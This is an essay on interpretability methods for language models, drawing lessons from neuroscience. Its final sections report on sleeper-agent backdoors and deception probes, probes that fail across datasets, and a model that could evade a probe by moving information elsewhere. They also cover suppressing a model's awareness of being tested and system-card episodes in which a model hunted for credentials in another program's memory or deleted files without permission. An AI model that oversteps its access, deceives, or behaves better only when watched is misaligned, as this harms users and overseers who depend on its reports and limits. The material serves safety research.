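The two gaps may also have different causes. A large language model has learned from a great deal of human writing, so explaining it may take enormous work even if researchers already have the right concepts. They also have a sampling problem, because they can read every activation on a given prompt but cannot run every possible prompt.

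Explainable AI for language models is also a "young field" that is far from its goals, according to *Understanding Large Language Models*, whereas neuroscientists have studied neurons for more than a century. Interpretability researchers turned from neurons to learned features around 2023, and some turned back in 2026. The J-lens had a proposed successor within about three months. The gap has lasted a few years while the tools changed this quickly, so it is only moderate evidence of a deep conceptual problem.

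### Older lessons for a newer field

Some neuroscientists have tried to help interpretability researchers avoid mistakes that neuroscientists made. In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), He, Achterberg and colleagues recommend studying a network at several levels together. They point out that neuroscientists learned to consider behaviour alongside wiring, population codes and single cells, because the responses of individual neurons were often not enough to show how a system computes.

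Vilas and colleagues add that researchers can use a finding at one level to decide what to look for at another. Neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits are involved in processing speech, but they made progress on what each part does only after proposing a series of computational steps and looking for the parts that carry them out. Interpretability researchers located factual knowledge in the middle MLP layers of a GPT model without first proposing such steps. Later work found that intervening on the layers that carry a fact did not reliably edit the fact. Vilas and colleagues suggest that researchers may have misjudged what the layers do because they had no step-by-step account of how the model recalls a fact.

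Vilas and colleagues also warn against expecting an explanation to emerge from a complete description of the parts. They repeat a verdict that large brain-mapping projects "overpromised and underdelivered", partly because one circuit rarely corresponds to one function. The fly models make this verdict look too harsh, but the researchers who built them had chosen a task or a behaviour in advance, as Vilas and colleagues recommend.

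In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Some small volumes of its brain appeared to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The researchers had tested a very large number of volumes without correcting for multiple tests, so a few matched by chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare this result with the plausible explanations that probes, sparse autoencoders and other methods can produce for networks with random weights. They want researchers to report how uncertain an explanation is and to test it against explicit alternatives. Full access to a model can make the problem worse, because the model may have millions of features and each one tested is another chance for a coincidental match.

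### From a finding to a mechanism

Hu and colleagues organise lessons like these into five principles. A researcher should treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis, check whether the system uses the information in that unit, work out what operation the unit performs, establish how the units depend on one another, and find out what stays the same when the conditions or the network change. After the last step, the researcher may need to go back and choose a different unit. Hu and colleagues also warn that every result depends on how it was measured. In activation patching, for example, the result can change with how researchers alter the prompt and which score they use.

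Human vision also shows a difference between the information a system contains and the information it uses. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Language models likewise encode grammatical properties that their training task did not require.

An experiment on mice shows how researchers can test how parts of the brain depend on one another. While a mouse waits to make a movement it has already chosen, neurons on both sides of a region in the front of the brain show activity that predicts the movement. To test whether each side can hold the plan alone or needs the other, experimenters briefly silenced one side. Its activity was disrupted but soon returned to its course. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the end of the delay. Researchers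 needed both tests to show that either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

A circuit's organisation is sometimes more stable than its parts. Hu and colleagues cite studies of language models in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant over training and across model sizes, although different components carried it out. Simulated lobster stomach circuits showed a similar pattern.

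Hu and colleagues argue from past cases and do not test whether researchers who follow the principles reach better explanations. One of their cases is the history of neuroscience. Neuroscientists first tried to explain perception through selective cells, such as neurons that respond to faces, then through codes spread across populations of neurons, and then through the way population activity changes over time. Researchers studying image-recognition networks also began with selective units, in their case ones that detect objects, and later found that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance for the task.

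This parallel may not extend to language models. Mixed responses are common in mouse cortex, but Cammarata's audits suggest they are the exception among a language model's MLP neurons. If the audits are right, the neuroscientist's habit of distrusting single units could mislead someone studying MLP layers.

### Prediction and explanation

While interpretability researchers were borrowing from neuroscience, many neuroscientists were moving towards machine learning's traditional focus on prediction. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes this exchange. Neuroscientists now use a platform called Brain-Score to rank models by how well they predict neural recordings, and they train large "foundation models" on neural data. Machine-learning researchers now look for causal mechanisms inside their networks.

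The essay argues that prediction cannot replace explanation, and uses the Parkinson's drug L-DOPA to show why. The drug relieves symptoms by raising dopamine levels, and it can also cause headaches. An algorithm could therefore predict from a patient's headaches that the symptoms will improve. But if the patient takes a painkiller, the headaches go away and the improvement remains, so headaches no longer predict improvement while dopamine levels still do. On this view, causal relations are predictive relations that hold up under intervention, and researchers must measure and change a system's parts to find them.

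The author is also pessimistic about the tools that machine learning researchers have borrowed from neuroscience. Circuit searches can take an impractical number of interventions in the worst case, and tests that tie a function to particular units can identify the wrong ones. Low-dimensional summaries can match a model's behaviour on familiar data and fail on new data. Researchers discovered these failures in artificial networks, where they could check the answer, and the author thinks neuroscientists should worry about using the same tools on brains. That is a fair inference about what the tools can establish by themselves, but the failures are weaker evidence of how often the tools go wrong in a brain.

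Neuroscientists disagree about whether models that predict brain responses will help them understand brains (*Future of AI brain models sparks debate*, The Transmitter, 2026). *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding*, also in The Transmitter, makes the sceptical case with an example from astronomy. Ptolemy's model, with the Earth at the centre, predicted the positions of the planets well for a thousand years. Newton's theory barely improved the predictions, but it explained the orbits, the tides and falling apples with one law. A transformer trained on motor-cortex recordings might likewise predict firing rates very well without showing what the circuit computes.

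Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, are more hopeful. They review two decades of progress in mapping brains synapse by synapse, and expect AI to help create a new definition of "understanding" based on function. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) takes a position between the two. It argues that prediction is no substitute for a mechanism, but that researchers can look for mechanisms inside a predictive model and then test them in brains. Even a mechanism that the brain turns out not to use could lead to a useful experiment.

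### Interpretability methods on neural data

Neuroscience and AI research now share some methods. According to *Understanding Large Language Models*, neuroscientists developed representational similarity analysis in 2008 for recordings of human brain activity, and researchers had applied it to artificial networks by 2020. The method measures how similarly a system responds to each pair of stimuli, so researchers can compare a brain with a model without matching neurons to units.

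Sparse decomposition needs only a record of activity, which makes it easy to use on brains. The method that Ba and colleagues used on dopamine neurons, called DUNL, describes a neuron's firing as a sum of short response shapes:

activity at time t ≈ a₁k₁(t − t₁) + a₂k₂(t − t₂) + …

Each k is a shape, each a is its strength, and each numbered t is the time it begins. Suppose k₁ stands for the salience of an event and k₂ for its value. If a neuron's response to a reward is 3k₁ + 2k₂ and its response to a loud noise is 3k₁, the neuron encodes the two events as equally salient but only the reward as valuable. DUNL can separate these components for one neuron on one trial, without averaging. Ba's team also used it on neural responses to whisker touches and odour pulses.

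The team developed the method from its own earlier research, so it is better described as a parallel invention than as a borrowing from work on language models. It shares with that work the weakness that a person usually has to label the components, and Ba leaves open whether those components are the true ones.

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, apply a sparse autoencoder to what units do instead of how active they are. In its simplest form, a unit's contribution to an output y is

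contribution = h × ∂y/∂h

where h is the unit's activation and ∂y/∂h is how much the output changes when h changes slightly. A unit with an activation of 10 contributes nothing if the output doesn't depend on it. A unit with an activation of 2 contributes −6 if each extra unit of activation lowers the output by 3. The researchers mostly used a more careful version, whose contributions add up to the output. The autoencoder then finds "modes", which are groups of units that tend to act together.

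They tested this on ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, with 50,000 images. The modes matched the image categories better than modes found from activations did, especially in the middle layers. The researchers also disabled 2% of the channels (sets of units that detect the same pattern in different places), chosen from the two modes most closely linked to black widow spiders. The network became much worse at recognising those spiders and hardly any worse at other categories.

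They then applied the method to artificial networks that predict activity in the retina. They found how the models' interneurons, the cells between input and output, act together, and what makes the models' output cells change which patterns they respond to. Researchers can calculate ∂y/∂h in a model but not in a living eye, so these results are hypotheses about real interneurons until someone tests them there. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (2026) similarly argues that networks that turn brain activity into speech are worth studying because researchers can control and change them.

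### Changing the system to make it readable

Developers can retrain a model with a different design or objective to make it easier to understand, whereas neuroscientists cannot rebuild an animal's brain for this purpose. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls this approach "intrinsic interpretability". In the attempts described earlier, the neurons in Bricken and colleagues' redesigned models were still polysemantic, but those in Cammarata's retrained image network became much easier to interpret. In both cases the explanation applies to the new network, so it is useful in practice only if developers are willing to deploy that network.

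Training can also make an earlier explanation outdated. For example, a researcher who examined only Haiku's base model would have missed harm pressure.

A harder problem arises if developers use a reading of the model's internals to train it. Suppose a probe detects some unwanted behaviour by reading A − B from the two made-up neurons, and the developers penalise the model whenever the probe detects that behaviour. The model could learn to stop the behaviour, or it could keep the behaviour and carry the same information in a third neuron, C, which the probe does not read. Either change would remove the penalty, and the probe's output would look the same in both cases.

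The nearest equivalent in neuroscience is a brain-computer interface, which gives an animal feedback on its own neural activity. Even with that feedback, the monkeys that Sadtler and colleagues studied made little progress when the task required patterns of neural activity outside their usual manifold. Gradient descent can adjust every weight in a model over millions of examples, so there is less reason to expect a model's representations to stay where a probe first detected them.

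## How can an explanation be told from a convenient summary?

A summary of a system's activity can be accurate without explaining anything the system does. Three questions, best asked in order, help to distinguish the two. Is the information present in the activity? Does the system use it? If so, what role does it play in producing the behaviour? *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* warns that researchers are tempted to skip a step, either by reading a variable with a probe and concluding that the model uses it, or by finding a component that affects behaviour and assuming they know what it does.

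### Information that is present but unused

A probe can show whether information is present in a system's activity, but not whether the system uses it. Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, looked for evidence of both, using brain scans of people looking at pictures of objects. At each location in the brain, they trained a classifier to separate, for example, animate objects from inanimate ones, and measured how far the activity for each picture lay from the classifier's boundary. Pictures near the boundary are hard to classify, so if the brain relies on the same information, people should also be slower to categorise them. The researchers therefore compared these distances with the reaction times of other people who had categorised the same pictures.

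| Distinction | Locations where the classifier worked | Locations where distance predicted reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate, first set of pictures | 11,745 | 6,410 |
| Animate or inanimate, second set | 8,824 | 2,015 |
| Face or body | 10,661 | 226 |
| Human or animal | 4,863 | 0 |

Activity at the locations in the last column predicted reaction times for animate objects and faces, but no location did so for inanimate objects or bodies. Much of the visual system therefore contains category information with no sign that people's decisions depend on it. However, with only 15 people in each set of scans, the study could have missed weak relationships, and Grootswagers and colleagues point out that a correlation with reaction time does not show that the activity causes the decision.

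The answer can also depend on the task. Singer, Karapetian and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and characterizing scene representations relevant for categorization behavior*, applied the same method to photographs of places such as beaches and bedrooms. Activity in one set of brain areas predicted how quickly people judged whether a scene was natural or man-made, and activity in largely different areas predicted how quickly they recognised the type of place. When people had to ignore the scene and report the colour of a small cross, the relationship reversed, perhaps because information about the scene interfered with the task.

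Researchers can test directly whether a language model uses a piece of information by removing that information. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that uses the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model, to tell whether a statement is true. They told the model to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. Using a sparse autoencoder, they made two rankings of features, one by how closely each feature matched the probe's direction and the other by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

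Removing features that were on both lists changed the model's answer for up to 27% of statements. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The comparison favours the shared features, because the researchers chose them partly for their estimated effect on the answer. It still shows that the probe's weights alone are a poor guide to which features the model uses. The third question also remains open. In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", so removing the features pushed the model towards one answer rather than making it more honest.

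*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could often recover which broader category a word belongs to in Qwen3 14B, but that the directions they found had little influence on the words the model predicted. In two Llama models, the directions scored fairly well both at recovering the category and at influencing predictions.

A probe can also fail to detect information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined transformers that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, a linear probe read the count poorly from the activations for the parts of the image that contained objects, yet changing those activations changed the model's answer. In the last layers, the probe read the count well from the activations for the same parts, but changing those activations had almost no effect, probably because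 the model had already moved the count to the position it uses for its answer.

### Silencing, lesions and compensation

An experimenter who removes a part to see whether the system uses it can get different results depending on how she removes it. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) studied this in the zebra finches mentioned earlier. They targeted a brain region called Nif, which sends excitatory signals to HVC, the region thought to generate the timing of the song. When they silenced Nif with a drug in five birds, the birds' songs became as variable and unstructured as the babbling of young finches. They also destroyed Nif in five birds. These birds did not sing for two days, but when they started again, their songs were close to normal. They could not have relearned the song by practising, because they had not sung in the meantime.

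To find out what had happened during those two days, the researchers recorded from HVC while they destroyed Nif on one side of the brain. In the four birds that lost most of Nif, HVC's resting activity dropped at once and recovered over the following hours. Some of the birds' first songs were badly degraded, but by the second day the song was reliably normal, and HVC's activity during singing also returned to its earlier pattern.

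Nif seems to supply excitation that HVC normally relies on, but it does not store the song. A researcher who only examined the birds two days after a lesion might have concluded that Nif had no role. Otchy and colleagues found the same mismatch in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing part of motor cortex disrupted the skill, even though the skill survives permanent damage there.

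Removing one part at a time can also be misleading when two parts can do the same job. *Methods matter* describes two brain areas that can each trigger rapid eye movements. An animal that permanently loses one area has only temporary problems, unless it loses the other too, in which case the problems last. Someone who tested each area alone might decide that neither was necessary.

The mouse experiment on planned movements avoided this mistake by silencing each side of premotor cortex alone and then both sides together. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016, *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*) also cut the fibres that connect the two hemispheres, and each side could still maintain activity for the planned movement by itself. Each side therefore needs the connection to restore the other's planning activity, but not to maintain its own.

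Later work complicates this account. In *Cerebellar Contribution to Preparatory Activity in Motor Neocortex*, researchers disturbed the same planning activity on both sides at once by way of the cerebellum. The activity quickly returned, so other brain areas may also keep a copy of the information. A part's role can also change after damage. *Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex* reports that when researchers suppressed one side of a mouse brain area that controls eye movements, the other side began to encode movements in a different direction and helped to compensate.

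Language models can compensate for a removed component within a single forward pass, without any change to their weights. Suppose an attention head adds 3 to the score of the right answer. If researchers remove the head, later layers receive a different residual stream and might add 2 more than usual, so the score falls by only 1. That drop correctly measures the effect of removing the head, but it understates what the head normally contributes. Silencing Nif instead exaggerates its role, because the rest of the song circuit has no time to adjust.

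Removing more parts will not always show whether an account is an explanation or a convenient summary. A more informative test is to propose what operation a part performs and work out what else should be true if it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* recommends predicting where and when an intervention should have an effect, which later quantities should change, and which should stay the same.

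### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction turns such predictions into a formal test of whether a simple high-level model responds to interventions as the detailed system does. Supporters want it to protect the field from "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) puts it. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define what it means for a physical system to carry out an algorithm. The central condition is

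τ(result of L after intervention i) = result of H after intervention ω(i)

L is the detailed system, such as a neural network, and H is the simple model. The map τ translates states of L into states of H, and ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. If researchers intervene on L and translate the resulting state with τ, they should get the same state of H as if they had translated the intervention with ω and made it in H.

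For example, a network receives three numbers and outputs their sum, a + b + c. The hypothesis is that it first stores S = a + b and then adds c. On the input (1, 2, 3), which researchers call the base, S is 3 and the output is 6. On a second input, the source, (4, 5, 6), S is 9. The researchers run the network on the base but insert the value of S from the source. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. This test is called an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which researchers use the hypothesis to predict the exact output.

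Another network might store T = b + c first and then add a. It gives the same ordinary answers for every input, so no test of its normal behaviour could distinguish it from the first network. It has no S to swap. But researchers who mistook T for S would insert T = 11 from the source and get 1 + 11, which is also 12. The wrong hypothesis passes by coincidence, and only other sources reveal the mistake:

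| Source | Prediction | Network that stores a + b | Network that stores b + c |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| (4, 5, 10) | 12 | 12 | 16 |
| (7, 5, 6) | 15 | 15 | 12 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report how often the prediction is correct.

A high-level variable can correspond to a group of units. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, a small network computes whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are equal. One neuron outputs x₁ − x₂ if the difference is positive and zero otherwise, and another does the same for x₂ − x₁. The two neurons have the same activation only when the inputs are equal, so together they represent the variable "equal or not", although neither does alone. If the network passes the interchange tests, this is a mesoscale explanation.

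### When too many explanations fit

A network can pass these tests for several hypotheses at once. Suppose a third network copies a, b and c into separate units and adds all three in its last step. Researchers could treat the copies of a and b together as S. Whenever they swapped both copies, the output would match the prediction, even though the network never stores a + b. But the hypotheses that it adds b and c first, or a and c first, would also pass every test.

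This is a simple case of non-identifiability, where the evidence does not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that many algorithms can match the same neural network, according to Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that even one network and one algorithm can be matched in several valid ways. Even when two models agree exactly under corresponding interventions, the match may not show where the network keeps a variable, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains. A stricter version of causal abstraction deals with this by giving each high-level variable its own group of components, with no overlap between groups.

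A more serious problem is that if researchers can choose any translation, the translation can do almost all the computation itself. In the third network, for example, it did the addition that the network had not yet done. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that performs the task. The main assumptions are that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input, that every possible answer can be produced by some activation at each layer, and that the network has enough units in the right order to match the algorithm's steps. Roughly, if an activation identifies the input, a complicated enough translation can compute what the algorithm would have stored and then select an activation that gives the required answer.

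They also tested this on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm first worked out the order in which the names appeared. With a powerful non-linear translation, the algorithm's predictions were correct 100% of the time, even in models with random weights that could not do the task. Linear translations, which treat variables as directions, came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

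Researchers can avoid the theorem by allowing only linear translations, but they then have to assume that the network stores its variables as directions, which Hewitt's counterexamples call into question. A better safeguard may be to test the match on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested the translation on sentences with names it had not been trained on, it mostly failed, because it had fitted the familiar names without capturing a procedure that worked for names in general. They conclude that generalisation should play a crucial role in such analyses. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that the question of which translations to allow is best explored together with generalisation and prediction.

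Non-identifiability is less of a problem when competing explanations agree about everything a researcher wants to know. In the third network, all three hypotheses correctly predict the results of their own swaps, and each describes part of what the network does. The choice between explanations matters when they predict different results in a case someone cares about, such as an unusual prompt.

Finding an explanation can also be difficult. Adolfi and colleagues showed that searching for circuits is intractable in the worst case. One reason, according to The Transmitter, is that the number of experiments can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Twenty neurons have about a million possible subsets to silence, and 40 have about a trillion. Accepting an approximate answer does not remove the difficulty. But a worst-case result applies to the hardest possible networks, and a trained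 network may have structure that makes the search easier. Researchers have found circuits for some narrow tasks.

### Interpretability illusions

Around 2023, several groups described cases in which a standard method gave a convincing but misleading result. Makelov and colleagues described one of these "interpretability illusions", which can occur when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole activation. Suppose a network has two units. Unit X is −1 for French text and +1 for English text, but it has no effect on later parts of the network. Unit Z is 0 for both languages, but changing it would change the output.

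Suppose researchers patch the direction that gives X and Z equal weight. The base input is French, with activations (−1, 0), and the source input is English, with activations (1, 0). To raise the sum of the two units from the French value of −1 to the English value of 1, the patch adds 1 to each unit, which gives (0, 1). The output changes because the patch switched on a route through Z that neither language normally activates. The researchers might wrongly conclude that the network uses this direction to represent language, although it never used X.

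Wu and colleagues dispute the label "illusion". They replied that an intuitively correct explanation can also fit the technical description of an illusion, and that the examples found in practice came partly from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the method. Sutter and colleagues still cite the risk but note that others have disputed some of these criticisms. Researchers can reduce the risk by patching X and Z separately and by checking whether the patched activations resemble any that occur on ordinary inputs.

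Friedman and colleagues described a different failure, in which a simplified version of a model matches the original on familiar data but not on new data. The neurons A and B from earlier show how this can happen. If an experimenter records them only while the animal stands still, the sum of their firing rates never changes, so she could reasonably discard it and reproduce both rates exactly from the difference A − B. When the animal starts to run, both rates rise by 4 spikes per second, but the difference stays the same and the summary misses the change. More recordings of the animal standing still would not have revealed the problem.

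Finding where a model stores a fact also doesn't reliably show where to edit it. Hase and colleagues found that a fact could be changed by editing layers outside the location that the standard method identified. Similarly, a rider can stop the dirt bike from the first section by braking the rear wheel, although the engine produces the force. This doesn't show that the wheel drives the bike or that the engine is unimportant. A successful edit is likewise weak evidence about where the model normally stores a fact, so Hase and colleagues' result does not prove that the original location was wrong.

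### What a good coarse explanation can do

An explanation does not have to cover every component. Williams and colleagues propose judging a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and a coarse description can do well by that standard. The description should predict the results of interventions that were not used to construct it. For example, descriptions of population activity in monkeys predicted which activity patterns the animals would fail to produce with a brain-computer interface.

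An explanation should also hold on new inputs. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, give the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not predicted this error, and highlighting the label as the important part of the image would not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name. This let them explain the error and predict similar ones without tracing every connection in the model.

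Kästner and Crook want such findings to lead to an account of how a whole model works. Until one exists, anyone giving a coarse explanation should say where it stops applying. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space changes which language Claude names but not which language it writes in, and leaving out the second result would make the swap seem to control more than it does.

Otchy and colleagues' explanation of the finches' recovery shows that a coarse account can be useful but needs limits. They modelled HVC as a chain of neurons in which each link triggers the next. When they removed the input from Nif, activity moved along the chain more slowly and often died out before the end. When the simulated neurons gradually became easier to excite, the chain worked again. It made little difference whether the cause was lower firing thresholds, changes in the cells' electrical resistance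 or stronger synapses, so the explanation doesn't depend on which of these a real finch uses.

The model deals with a loss of excitation, but HVC can be disturbed in other ways. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently blocked inhibitory neurons in HVC. The birds' songs recovered even though HVC's activity only partly returned to normal. A return to HVC's earlier activity pattern may explain why song recovers after the loss of Nif, but it does not explain recovery from every kind of damage.

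## What have coarse tools contributed to safety work?

A coarse tool reads or changes a summary of many units without tracing how the model computes that summary. Probes, steering vectors and the J-lens are coarse tools, and so is a feature or neuron when a researcher uses only its label. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted towards immediate safety work. One reason was that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the output may miss more. Another was that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

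So far, coarse tools have been most useful for detecting concepts that researchers had already named and for suggesting hypotheses to test in other ways. A direction's label has been much less useful for predicting what happens when someone removes that direction. Both generalisations have exceptions.

### Detecting a named concept

Sleeper agents are models that researchers train to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt, and then to do something harmful. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, Anthropic described probes that predict when such a model is about to misbehave. The researchers built them from generic pairs, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with "yes" and once with "no". The pairs contained no information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour, but the probes had an AUROC above 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a probe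 gives a higher score to a random harmful case than to a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The training that created the sleeper agents may have made their misbehaviour unusually easy to detect.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) studied deception by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an ordinary open model. They trained probes on simple examples and tested them in more realistic settings, where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. They report AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. They still considered this too weak for a robust defence.

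Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe flags 95% of deceptive responses and about 1% of honest ones. Out of a million responses, it would flag 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and about 10,000 honest ones, so more than 99% of the flagged responses would be honest. The probe could still be a useful first filter if a person or a second model checks what it flags.

A probe with a high AUROC can also perform poorly at the strict thresholds a monitor needs. *AgentDecept* (2026) took records of Gemini models using tools under pressure, replayed them through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and tested probes on GLM's activations. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the records that contained falsification when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the threshold allowed 1%. GLM was only reading about the falsification,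 so its activations can indicate that a record looks deceptive but not what Gemini represented at the time.

Probes may also fail on a kind of deception that was not in their training data. *Cross Dataset Transfer Evaluation of Deception Probes* trained probes on each of three datasets and tested them on the other two, in five models. The mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on new examples from the same dataset, but 0.468 across datasets, slightly worse than guessing. In 11 of the 30 cross-dataset tests, the AUROC was below 0.5, so the probe tended to rate honest responses as more deceptive than deceptive ones. The insider-trading result shows that a probe can transfer from simple examples to a realistic case, but success seems to depend heavily on the training data.

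One possible reason is that models encode deception in many directions at once. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained probes to separate deceptive from honest arguments written by models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Probes on the smallest models did no better than chance, those on models with more than 7 billion parameters reached 70–80% accuracy, and those on versions trained for reasoning exceeded 90%. The researchers then repeatedly removed the direction a probe had found and looked for another, finding between 20 and nearly 100 directions, depending on the model. Two datasets could therefore lead to different probes that each work on the dataset they were trained on, and deleting one direction would leave much of the information in place.

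More elaborate tools have not clearly outperformed simple probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that classifiers built on SAE features did worse than linear probes, especially on kinds of request missing from the training data. The team then put less effort into SAEs. A probe on the original activation avoids the SAE's reconstruction errors.

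Shone and Dunlap used neurons as detectors. These beat keyword search and needed no labelled examples, but they usually didn't beat trained classifiers. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked each neuron using the passages that activated it most, an automated description of it and its J-lens readout. When good labelled examples are available, training a classifier is usually the better choice.

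### Building a direction from contrasting prompts

In 2023 Zou and colleagues gave the name "representation engineering" to a set of methods for finding directions that stand for concepts such as honesty, and then using them to read or change a model's behaviour. They compared their approach to the Hopfieldian view of the brain, which explains cognition through the states of a population. A common version starts with pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept of interest, and calculates

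v = average of (activation with the concept − activation without it)

For example, suppose a researcher wants a direction for "this is a test". A prompt about coding gives the activation (6, 3) when it mentions a test and (2, 2) when it doesn't. A prompt about medicine gives (5, 8) and (3, 9). The differences are (4, 1) and (2, −1), and their average is (3, 0). Each subtraction removes the subject matter, and averaging cancels the smaller leftover differences. To steer the model away from the concept, the researcher subtracts a multiple of (3, 0) from its activations. But if every prompt that mentions a test is also more formal than its partner, the direction will include formality too.

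Researchers have used such directions to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, safety tests will underestimate how often it misbehaves in ordinary use. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed representations of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common.

Anthropic repeated the experiment on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, and described the results in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks. The researchers built three vectors, one each for recognising a test, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. As controls, they built vectors from sentences unrelated to safety, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. They scaled each vector to about a tenth of the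 length of a typical activation before subtracting it, because stronger steering began to produce strange outputs.

In automated audits, where one AI system tries to draw bad behaviour out of another, suppressing the evaluation-awareness vectors made the model mention being tested less often and moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The largest increase was in cooperation with human misuse. Steering had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation, and even after steering, no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. The steered model also misbehaved less often than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

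The control vectors had effects that were smaller or indistinguishable from noise, so the content of the vectors seems to matter. What the steering removed is less clear. If the model had been hiding a tendency to deceive or seek power, we might expect those behaviours to increase most. The increase in cooperation with misuse could also mean that the vectors contained some general suspicion of the user, which helps a model refuse harmful requests whether or not it is being tested.

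In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the J-lens readout sometimes included words such as "fake" and "fictional" during safety tests. Removing these representations could make the model behave maliciously when it otherwise had not.

### When a label predicts the wrong effect

In one episode from the Anthropic system card, a user asked Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model lacked the credentials to sign it. After the user insisted that the model had done this before, it searched the file system for credentials and then tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points in the search.

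Amplifying the feature and suppressing it both made the model search less. A researcher who had only the label might have expected the two changes to have opposite effects. Suppressing the feature left the model carrying on with the task by ordinary means, without considering looking in the program's memory. Amplifying it often made the model describe the task as unsafe and refuse to continue.

Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative judgement of it. Slight amplification can make the action more likely by bringing it up, while strong amplification leads to refusal. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased misbehaviour and stronger amplification reduced it. Hewitt had to search for artificial vectors whose effects varied with strength, but this case came from an ordinary investigation of a commercial model.

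Labels for emotions were similarly misleading. The researchers took real coding sessions in which an earlier version of the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. They cut each session off just before that action and had the model continue it many times. Adding vectors for "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, while vectors for frustration or paranoia made them less common. This is probably because the model stopped to think less often with the calm vectors and more often with the negative ones. Vectors for traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" also increased thinking and reduced destructive actions, as their names suggest.

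The same pattern appeared without steering. Activity along the positive emotion vectors was higher, and activity along the negative and careful ones lower, before a destructive action than at similar moments when the model stopped to think. This makes it less likely that the steering results were an artefact of pushing the model into an unnatural state. The card also reports that the effects of individual features often changed during training, so researchers may have to repeat such tests on each new version.

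A direction that works for detection may not work for control. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the hidden behaviours of 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They built a direction from the six questions Anthropic had used for its sleeper-agent probes, but steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a suspicious model wouldn't know the trigger. The researchers also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss damage steering does to a model's written answers.

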